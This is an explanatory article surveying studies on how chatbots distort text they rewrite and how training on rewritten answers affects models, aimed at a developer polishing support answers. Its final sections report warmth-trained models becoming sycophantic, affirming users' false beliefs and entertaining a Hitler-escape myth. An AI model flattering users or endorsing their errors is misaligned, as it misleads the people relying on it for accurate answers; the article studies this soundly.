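*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student drafted an argument for or against self-driving cars, got feedback from a human expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each chatbot's revision with the student's own.

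The researchers tried five kinds of edit: a general revision, a "minimal" one, a grammar correction, an expansion, and the completion of an essay from its first paragraph. They embedded every version and plotted the results in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way, in many different directions. The chatbots' general revisions moved the essays much further and mostly in the same direction, into a region of the plot that contained no human essays.

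Word choice changed too. The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare word frequencies before and after revision. It is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and rises as the proportions differ more. The students' revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, although it changed the meaning least of the three chatbots.

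The large change after "minimal" edits doesn't show that chatbots ignore requests for restraint. The paper describes these edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix was just to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, so a large change is unsurprising.

The grammar prompt, which actually asked for a light edit, changed the essays much less. With one embedding model, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by about 0.04 and 0.05, while their "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.24 to 0.35. With another embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without expert feedback and by roughly three times as much with it. Some of the feedback concerned claims and evidence, so a chatbot could hardly follow it without changing the content. A developer who wants only the spelling fixed should therefore leave comments about content out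 of the prompt.

A small average shift can still hide a serious error. One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, instructed to revise for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The rewrite reverses the student's comparison, which no longer supports the conclusion that follows it.

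A similarity score can fail to detect a swap like this. "The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" contain exactly the same words, so the crude vectors above would give them a perfect 1. Abdulhai and colleagues write that chatbots frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count, so the share of essays with a changed conclusion is unknown.

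The same paper reports a separate trial in which 100 people wrote essays answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without a chatbot and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Of those 55, 27 used it heavily. GPT-4o classified the stance of each essay, and neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than in the group without a chatbot.

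This is weak evidence about editing. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Much of the heavy use was also drafting rather than editing a finished text.

### A study that found the content intact

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They found that chatbots keep the core content of a text but flatten its style. Their study, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers more than 880,000 texts, but chatbots rewrote only a small fraction of them. The rest are mainly Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 to 2024, which the researchers used to track how writing changed after the release of ChatGPT.

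For the controlled test of style, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text". They scored each text's complexity with five measures, including the share of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They report that rewriting cut the variance of the scores, which is how widely they spread around their average, by 21% to 50% across datasets and models. One combination of chatbot and prompt made the abstracts slightly more varied, but not to a statistically significant degree. A shop may want all its answers to sound alike, but a model trained on them could end up with a narrower style than the shop intended.

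Two checks provide evidence that the content survived. The researchers computed embedding similarity for each pair of texts, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95. Four of them also rated 20 pairs of stories on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.97. A 3 meant that the information had "only minor differences", so a rewrite could lose a "perhaps" and still score 3.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sourati and colleagues judged each rewrite against a fixed scale. Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether chatbots changed essays more than the essays' writers did, and whether the changes were all in the same direction. Eighty-six essays could each score above 0.95 and still all shift towards the same view. The scores also come from different embedding models, so a reader can't compare them directly.

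The prompts also differed. Several in the Sourati study explicitly told the chatbot to preserve the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues included expert feedback, and two of their five edits, completion and expansion, require new content. Their lightest edit, a grammar correction without feedback, gave a result close to Sourati and colleagues' result.

The remaining difference is what counts as content. In a story, it is mostly what happens. In one example from the Sourati study, the narrator is strapped to a chair. A rephrased version has the narrator twisting "from side to side", and in a more concise version the narrator can only twist "slightly". Few readers of a story would care, but in a set of back exercises these would be different instructions. In an argument, the content includes which side wins and how sure the writer is, and a single word can change either. The shoe policy from the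 first section is closer to an argument in this respect, because most of its meaning depends on "usually" and "if they're faulty".

### Edits that shift a political stance

The drift towards one view also appears in research on social media. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to improve human-written tweets on contested topics while keeping "the user's voice and meaning".

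To detect a change of stance, the researchers gave every text a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They averaged the embeddings of tweets that people had labelled as for or against a topic, then measured which average a new text was closer to, using five embedding models together. This method classified about 87% of the human tweets correctly, and 82% of those on feminism. The researchers had the models rewrite only tweets that it had classified correctly. The table gives the share of rewrites that ended up on the other side, for one small open model and one commercial model:

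| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these reversals are probably measurement errors. If hostile language is more common in tweets against feminism, a politer version may score as more favourable even when its argument is the same. Others are real. For example, a small Mistral model turned a sarcastic tweet about melting ice, tagged as calling climate change a hoax, into a sincere appeal tagged "ClimateAction". The researchers found that scores moved in the expected direction when they added a political viewpoint to the instructions, which suggests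 the method measures more than tone.

A chatbot's stated opinion on a topic doesn't reliably predict which way its edits will shift a text's meaning. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was only 0.41. On atheism, the models tended to express a favourable view but edit tweets in the opposite direction.

In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out rewrites that completely reversed the original meaning, because they thought people would be unlikely to post them. This assumption may be optimistic, since the writers in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) edited AI-written versions of their own opinions only 23% of the time. In a batch run, the original writer never sees the rewrite.

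Most shop policies take no political position, so the result is more relevant to answers about health, employment or welfare benefits, where the source answer may take an unfashionable one. Like a repeated stock opening, a small shift in the same direction across many answers is easy to miss when checking one pair at a time.

### Lost hedges in single sentences

The texts most like short factual answers are those Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) used in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They had five models rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which they chose because they contained a hedge or similar marker. The models paraphrased each sentence and also adapted it for a new audience, putting the scientific findings in newspaper style and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients.

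GPT-5.4 mini acted as judge. It saw the two versions without labels and decided which expressed more certainty, then did the same with the order reversed. If the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as a tie. These are the shares of rewrites in which the expressed certainty changed:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
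|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1, light version | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

These figures count even slight changes, so they are not error rates. People also agree only weakly about certainty, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 when 129 annotators judged 240 of the pairs. The model judge matched the group's average view better than a typical annotator did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable measure of a vague quality.

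The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number, because most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. In one radiology report, a chronic lung disease was a possible explanation for the scan findings, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

Changing the tone often made rewrites less faithful to the original meaning. In news style, Claude and Gemini adopted phrases such as "Scientists have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered", which present a tentative result as settled. An instruction to sound confident and professional could easily have the same effect on a support answer.

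The researchers also tried to reduce the distortion. Prompts designed to prevent it helped but did not eliminate it. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, increased it, mostly by making sentences more certain. Developers often choose this setting because it makes a run easier to repeat, but it may remove some hedges.

### Rewriting a text more than once

Developers may polish the same answers several times, perhaps for grammar, then tone, then layout, and each pass could lose some of the meaning. When Claude 4.5 Haiku paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, Belem and colleagues found that most of the change came in the first round. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts into other languages and back, and longer chains generally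 distorted the information more.

Laban and colleagues ran the hardest test of repeated editing, covering 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts to sheet music. To measure damage without having people write a correct answer for every edit, they used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Each test had ten such round trips, or 20 edits, with irrelevant files in the prompt as a distraction.

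The three best models scored as follows, where 100 means that the document came back intact:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

The older GPT-4o finished at 14.7. Given such fast progress, models released since this spring 2026 study probably do better still. Polishing a short answer is also far easier than reorganising a ledger of several thousand tokens. But the errors in the study were few and severe, and later edits built on them. That pattern carries over to rewritten answers, so a batch could contain mostly perfect text and a few badly wrong figures.

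Putting all the desired changes into one prompt is therefore safer than running several passes. If the result is disappointing, the developer should start again from the source answers rather than revise the rewritten ones, which is another reason to keep the originals.

### From essays and posts to short factual answers

The rates in these studies probably overstate how often a chatbot would change the meaning of a short answer, such as a two-line returns policy. An essay contains more argument that a chatbot could reframe, and a tweet may depend on sarcasm that it fails to recognise. However, each claim in a short answer matters more. If a rewrite drops one of a policy's two conditions, the policy is wrong, while an essay with ten arguments can lose one and still make its main point.

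The radiology sentences are a better guide, and certainty changed in 12.5% to 38.3% of their rewrites. This range is still only a rough guide for a support archive, because it comes from small or older models and from sentences that the researchers selected partly for their hedges. An answer such as "the shop closes at six" contains no hedge that a rewrite could remove. Belem and colleagues also measured only certainty, so a rewrite that changed a deadline from 30 days to 14 in an equally confident tone would count as undistorted.

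A model that expands an answer without a reference text may also guess at facts it doesn't know, and models differ greatly in how often they do this. In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often each model had guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

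Those figures measure recall, not rewriting. A rewriter works from a source answer and can often expand it safely by spelling out an abbreviation or explaining a step. But when a prompt demands more detail about an obscure product, the rewriter has to rely on recall, much as a model does when answering those test questions. A developer who has no reference text to supply would do better to leave such answers short.

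## Training experiments where rewritten answers gave better models

A rewriter that damages some answers may still be worth using if the trained model is better overall. Several research groups have tested this by training the same model twice, once on source answers and once on rewritten ones. Most found that rewriting helped, as the CoachLM study did. However, some counted correct answers, while others used a model to choose the better answer, a method that can favor an answer for its presentation.

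### ReAlign

One of the strongest cases for rewriting comes from Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reformatted Alignment*. Their pipeline, ReAlign, mainly changes the layout of answers. It works in five steps:

1. The researchers defined 46 types of task, from writing emails to checking facts, and wrote a format for each by hand. The format for maths puzzles has a short analysis, a step-by-step solution, an explanation, and then the result with a conclusion.
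2. A small model sorts each question into one of the 46 types. It chose the right type for 78% of test questions.
3. For five types that depend on facts, such as open questions and how-to requests, the pipeline collects up to five snippets from a Google search.
4. GPT-3.5 decides whether the format suits the question. If it does, GPT-3.5 rewrites the answer, with any snippets in the prompt. Stories, poems and translations always keep their source answers.
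5. Simple rules restore the source answer if the rewrite is less than half as long, if only one of the two versions contains code, or if the rewrite of an exam answer lacks the right result.

All the safeguards in the last two steps are automatic. People wrote the formats, labelled questions to train the sorting model, and judged some of the trained models' replies. The paper does not report that anyone compared the rewritten training answers with their sources.

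The restoring rules catch crude failures, such as a reply that contains only the sentences GPT-3.5 changed, but they would not catch the shoe refusal from the first section, which is longer than its source and contains no code. GPT-3.5 also writes two versions of each answer and the program keeps the longer one, which slightly favors additions.

The clearest gains were in maths. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and compared the last number in each reply with the right answer. To find out whether extra explanation would do as well as a new format, they also had GPT-3.5 write step-by-step explanations without the format:

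| Training answers | Average length in tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.77% | 61.25% |
| With explanations | 342 | 48.60% | 53.37% |
| With the ReAlign format | 328 | 56.63% | 68.16% |

(The paper's main results give Mistral a smaller gain, from 57.62% to 62.47%.)

These scores measure correctness, and LLaMA's gain of almost ten points is large. GPT-3.5 rewrote every GSM8K answer, and the paper lists no filter for checking the rewritten maths answers. Any errors GPT-3.5 introduced were evidently too few or too harmless to cancel the benefit.

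A prompt that simply asks for more detail may not improve the training data. Adding explanations made the answers slightly longer than the ReAlign format did, but barely helped LLaMA and lowered Mistral's score by almost eight points. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, LLaMA did about as well with explanations (7.30%) as with the format (7.14%), so the format's advantage did not hold on every test.

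In three existing datasets of general questions, ReAlign changed between 15.9% and 29.9% of the answers. An answer counted as changed only if the word-level edits amounted to more than a fifth of the longer version's length, so an answer that lost only the word "not" would count as unchanged.

The gains here were smaller and are weaker evidence about correctness. The trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805 instructions, rose by 1.4 to 4.0 points with GPT-3.5 as judge. In a separate readability comparison, people declared more ties than GPT-4 did, and the researchers suspect that the new layout influenced GPT-4's judgments.

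Reformatting only 5% of the Alpaca answers gave about two-thirds of the general improvement that came from reformatting the full 29.9%. In a set of 52,000 pairs, 5% is 2,600 answers, few enough for a small team to compare each one with its source. A developer who mainly wants a consistent style could rewrite a small share, check all of it and leave the rest unchanged.

The evidence on factuality is much weaker. The researchers took 100 questions with verified answers and had GPT-4 rate the trained model's replies against those answers from 1 to 10. For one dataset, Open-Platypus, the average rose from 5.1 to 5.5, but only to 5.3 when GPT-3.5 rewrote the answers without search results. If ratings typically differ from their average by about 3 points, the average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.3, so differences this small could easily be chance. The model with the highest score, 5.6,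 was trained on answers that were rewritten whether or not the format suited the question.

### Answers the trained model might have written

Rewriting can help even when it changes no facts. In fine-tuning, the tokens a model was least likely to produce have the most effect on it, and an answer in an unfamiliar style contains many of them. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that a model can learn likely tokens with little change to its parameters, while learning unlikely ones disrupts its earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If so, a rewriter should use wording that the model being trained would be likely to produce.

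The model about to be trained is an obvious choice for rewriting the answers. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model sees each question with its source answer and writes its own response, using the source as a guide. The researchers then train the model on these responses. For maths problems, a program compares the response's final answer with the original and restores the source answer if they differ.

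They tested the method mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat. These are its scores before and after training on OpenFunctions, a dataset about calling software tools:

| Training answers | Tool use | GSM8K maths | HumanEval coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6% | 29.4% | 13.4% |
| Source answers | 34.8% | 21.5% | 9.8% |
| The model's own rewrites | 36.6% | 29.1% | 15.2% |

All three tests measure correctness. Training on the source answers taught the model to use tools but lowered its maths score by about eight points. Training on the model's own rewrites of those answers avoided nearly all of that loss. The coding figures are less reliable because HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the rise from 13.4% to 15.2% represents just three more problems solved.

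Self-rewriting also preserved more of the model's safety training. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-chat gave a safe reply to 99.8% of harmful requests. That rate fell to 82.1% after training on GSM8K's source answers and to 87.1% after training on rewritten ones. A program classified replies as safe by looking for certain keywords, so these figures partly measure phrasing.

The largest difference was on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge. The model's win rate fell from 66.0% to 23.4% after training on GSM8K's source answers, but was 66.7% after training on rewritten ones. This result is also the hardest to interpret, because the source answers are terse, and a model that has learned to be terse will lose many such comparisons even if its facts are right.

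Outside maths, a model that rewrites its own training answers can change their meaning without any check on the final result catching it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, warn of this and add two safeguards. If the rewrite's embedding similarity to the source answer falls below a threshold, they keep the source answer. Otherwise, another model merges the two versions several times, and model judges choose the merged answer most consistent with the source. The similarity threshold could still miss a dropped "not", but the judges at least receive both texts.

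Across three small models and five subject areas, RAFT improved accuracy by an average of 23.2% in relative terms over ordinary fine-tuning. Three larger models decided by majority vote which replies were correct. But RAFT also changes the training method, so the gain can't be attributed to the rewriting alone.

(A newer method has the same abbreviation, SDFT. As *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, the model sees a worked example and acts as its own teacher, and it produces the practice text during training. That leaves no finished set of rewritten answers for a person to check beforehand.)

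### How much of the gain comes from rewriting

Zhao and colleagues, whose failed maths rewrites appeared in the first section, measured how much closer rewriting brings an answer to what the model being trained would write itself. When the model solved a problem without help, they used its own solution as the training answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 28,752 of 48,006 problems without help and successfully retold the teacher's solution for another 11,620.

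For each answer, they calculated the log-probability, the loss formula from the first section with its sign reversed. A value closer to zero means the model assigns the answer a higher probability. Where Qwen had solved the problem unaided, its own solutions averaged −83 and the teacher's −184. Where it had retold the teacher's solution, its retellings averaged −259 and the teacher's originals −281. Retelling therefore brought the answers only slightly closer to what the model would have written, although these problems were also harder.

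Qwen's average accuracy on five maths tests was 30.3% after training on the full mixture, compared with 23.2% after training on the teacher's solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 15.4% before training. Its accuracy fell to 11.4% after training on the teacher's solutions but rose to 19.1% with the mixture.

Most of the new answers were fresh solutions, so rewriting accounts for only part of the gain. Zhao and colleagues separated the two effects in a further test with Qwen, using a training method that gives less weight to surprising tokens. Accuracy was 36.6% with the teacher's solutions, 38.4% when only retold answers replaced them, 38.8% with only fresh solutions, and 42.0% with both. Retelling alone therefore gave a modest gain of 1.8 points, and it depends on an automatic answer check that a developer with support emails doesn't have.

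Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *REInstruct*, report a larger effect, but from rougher material. They selected web pages full of advice, had one model invent a question that each page could answer, and had another turn the page into a direct reply. They then trained Llama-7b on about 3,000 human-written pairs plus 8,000 of these new ones. The win rates are from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge:

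| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written pairs only | 61.70% |
| Plus web pages as they stood | 49.19% |
| Plus pages rewritten by the model trained on the human-written pairs | 56.63% |
| Plus pages rewritten by a model trained on ChatGPT's rewrites | 63.78% |

Rewriting raised the win rate by almost 15 points compared with using raw web pages, but raw pages had lowered it, so the gain over using no web pages was only about two points. Web pages also contain a lot of text unrelated to the question, so a rewriter has more to improve in them than in a customer-service archive.

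The third row counts against the idea that a model learns best from its own words, because its rewrites produced a worse model than the human-written pairs alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model, which was trained on short instructions, struggled with the long rewriting prompt.

This comparison measured only preference. GPT-4 may have favoured the rewritten versions because they were more relevant, more polite or better organised, and the win rates do not show whether their advice was more accurate.

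### When true additions make a model less truthful

When a large chatbot expands a short answer, it may add true facts that the small model being trained has never learned. Training on those facts can make the small model less accurate about other things.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used simple questions about people, places and works, all with true answers. They collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, a Google model, using varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown to the model if none of the answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

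The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to test questions about other facts. A simple equation fits most of the variation in its test accuracy, in per cent:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and u is the same for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned the known half. This falls to 36.4% if training continues until the model has learned the unknown half too.

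Stopping early avoided most of the damage. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, they were clearly harmful. The model trained only on unknown facts did worst. On test questions that PaLM 2-S had reliably answered before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

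In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues found a similar effect with longer answers. They trained one copy of Llama-2 7B on each of two sets of short biographies. The original model had written both sets, the first without retrieved documents and the second with them. An automatic checker split each biography into claims and found that 39.1% were correct in the first set and 55.4% in the second. Yet the model trained on the second set was slightly less accurate, with 35.7% of its claims correct, compared with 37.9% for the model trained on the first. Its biographies had about as many correct claims but two more false ones each.

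A gap of 2.2 points on 183 test biographies is small, but it is surprising that such a large improvement in the training answers brought no benefit. Checking those answers for correctness would have favoured the set that produced the lower-scoring model.

This may not actually conflict with ReAlign, where search results went into the training answers and the factuality score rose. ReAlign used search results for only five of its 46 task types and left most answers unchanged, and its test had only 100 questions. Lin and colleagues trained only on biographies, so almost every training answer was dense with facts.

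Training a model on true facts can do harm. One explanation is that training on confident answers to questions the model couldn't have answered teaches it to answer confidently whether or not it has stored the answer. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found more support for another explanation, that new facts interfere with similar ones the model has already stored.

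In one experiment, researchers taught a small Qwen model invented facts about entities named with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, or random codes. After learning that Bergadena was in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random codes did almost no damage. If the model had merely picked up a habit of guessing, both kinds of facts should have done similar harm. The facts a rewriter adds are usually about real people, places and products, whose names are more like Bergadena than random codes.

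Kaplan and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but its accuracy on facts outside the training set fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. A developer who checked only the AlpacaEval score would have missed this decline. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, the AlpacaEval score reached 52.3% and factual accuracy rose to 85.2%.

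### Rewriting to fit what the model knows

If unknown facts cause the problem, a rewriter could remove them. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning and compare several ways to do it. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model not yet trained to follow instructions, and 3,468 question-answer pairs from a public dataset written by volunteers.

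The first new method, Evidence Rewrite, discards the source answer to any question that calls for facts. The base model writes a new answer, a program splits it into claims and looks each one up in Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini writes a final answer from the claims that Wikipedia supports. The idea is that the base model has probably already learned the claims it produces, and the lookup removes the wrong ones.

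Recall Rewrite edits the source answer. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and writes five questions about each. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then removes the unknown claims, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims remained.

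Becker and colleagues then had the trained models write biographies of 500 people and automatically checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table includes two older methods. FLAME's method trains on the base model's own unchecked answers to factual questions, and UNIT-cut removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate and are calculated from the columns on either side.

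| Training answers | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source answers | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 4 |
| FLAME | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims by more than three-quarters, but it also halved the number of supported claims, and the model refused to write biographies for half of the people. The paper's main measure counts a refusal as fully accurate, which lifts the score from 34.1% to 76.4%. Becker and colleagues attribute this to a more cautious model and do not claim that it writes better biographies at the same level of detail. UNIT-cut looks like the better choice for a developer who needs answers, since it removed about a third of the unsupported claims and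 almost none of the supported ones.

These results measure correctness, though with an automatic checker. The researchers also tested the cause more directly by making three training sets with the same questions and the same number of refusals, but different shares of claims the model already knew. When the model knew every claim in the training set, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it wrote had support. The figure was 39.5% when it knew half the claims and 39.1% when it knew none. Removing some of the unfamiliar facts may therefore achieve little if many remain, although three data points from one model are weak evidence. The researchers also could not keep the number of claims per answer constant, and answers in the first set contained more on average.

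Recall Rewrite would be a poor fit for the shop. No base model can recall that this shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the method would probably delete the one fact the customer needs. It could also delete an unfamiliar exception and leave a familiar general rule, making a true answer false. A person comparing the versions would find claims missing from many answers and would have to decide whether what remains of each answer is still true.

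Becker and colleagues consider fine-tuning a poor way to teach new facts and recommend retrieval, in which a program finds the relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The shop could do the same in training by including its returns policy in the question of each pair. The method used by Becker and colleagues doesn't count a claim as depending on the model's stored knowledge if the prompt already contains it. The model would then learn to use the policy in the prompt instead of memorising it, and whoever checks the rewritten answers could compare them with the policy.

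## Training experiments where harm did not show in any single answer

A developer could check every rewritten answer against its source, find no false claims, and still train a model that makes more mistakes. The best evidence is a study in *Nature*, in which chatbots became less accurate after training on friendlier answers. Other experiments have found that a model can pass on a preference to another model through text that never mentions it.

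### Training on warmer answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. They selected 1,617 of them, balanced across six categories such as factual questions, advice and coding. GPT-4o then rewrote each of the 3,667 chatbot answers in these conversations to sound warmer.

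The rewriting prompt was much stricter than the shop's prompt in the first section. It appears in the appendix of an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The prompt required GPT-4o to preserve all factual details, leave code and equations unchanged, and add as little as possible, while also expressing empathy, offering reassurance and validating the user's feelings.

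The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen rewritten answers with their sources but don't report how many, if any, failed. Even if none did, the error rate across all the rewritten answers could still be several per cent.

They then fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. For the four open models they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The main results come from models trained on two passes through the data.

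To measure accuracy, the researchers asked each model 500 questions from each of three tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine). They also asked 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the replies. Two of the researchers graded 235 replies as a check; one agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of them and the other on 86%.

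The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests, which is large given that the original models had error rates of 4% to 35%. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and wrote that many people believe he escaped.

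The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened to 11 points when users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, whether or not they also stated a belief.

Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on the GSM8K maths problems. The one clear exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

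### How 7 points became "10 to 30"

The abstract in *Nature* gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, yet none of the four averages above reaches 10. The likely explanation is that the range describes the harder conditions, in which the researchers added an emotional remark, a false belief or both to the question. The detailed results in the preprint make it possible to check this. They give each model's accuracy, averaged over the four tests, for 18 ways of asking the questions. These are some of the increases in error, in percentage points:

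| Model | Plain question | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points. About a third of the 90 combinations of model and wording lost 10 points or more, most of them with Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest loss was 27.5 points, but these figures are averages over four tests, so the loss on a single test could have been larger.

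The explanation therefore holds for the upper end of the range, but the loss can be smaller than 10 points. For a developer whose users mostly ask plain questions, the average loss of 7 points is a better guide. Losses on plain questions still varied widely by model, from almost nothing for Llama-8B to 15 points for Mistral-Small.

### Did the rewriting damage the facts?

GPT-4o may have introduced factual errors that the check of 50 answers missed. To find out whether something other than warmth had caused the harm, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same answers, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the original models or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. On plain questions, Llama-70B's accuracy rose from 78% to 85%.

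According to the preprint's appendix, GPT-4o made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones rather than by rewriting the originals. If the first rewrite had changed a dose or dropped an exception, the cold answer would normally have kept the mistake, and the cold models should have performed worse too. They didn't, so ordinary factual errors from rewriting are unlikely to be the main cause.

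This inference depends on GPT-4o having made the cold answers from the warm ones. In the main text of the *Nature* article, Ibrahim and colleagues do not mention this order and write only that the cold set used the same conversations. If GPT-4o had made the cold answers directly from the originals, a factual error in the warm set would not have carried over, and the cold models' good results would be weaker evidence that the warm answers were sound.

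Even with the order in the preprint, one kind of damage could have gone undetected. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold, and the warm answer begins "You're right to want to feel better quickly". A careless rewriter might shorten that to "You're right", which falsely confirms the user's claim. Because the phrase also sounds warm, the second rewrite would probably delete it, so the cold set can't rule out harm from misplaced agreement. Someone comparing the warm answer with its source could spot the change, but only if they checked friendly phrases for false claims.

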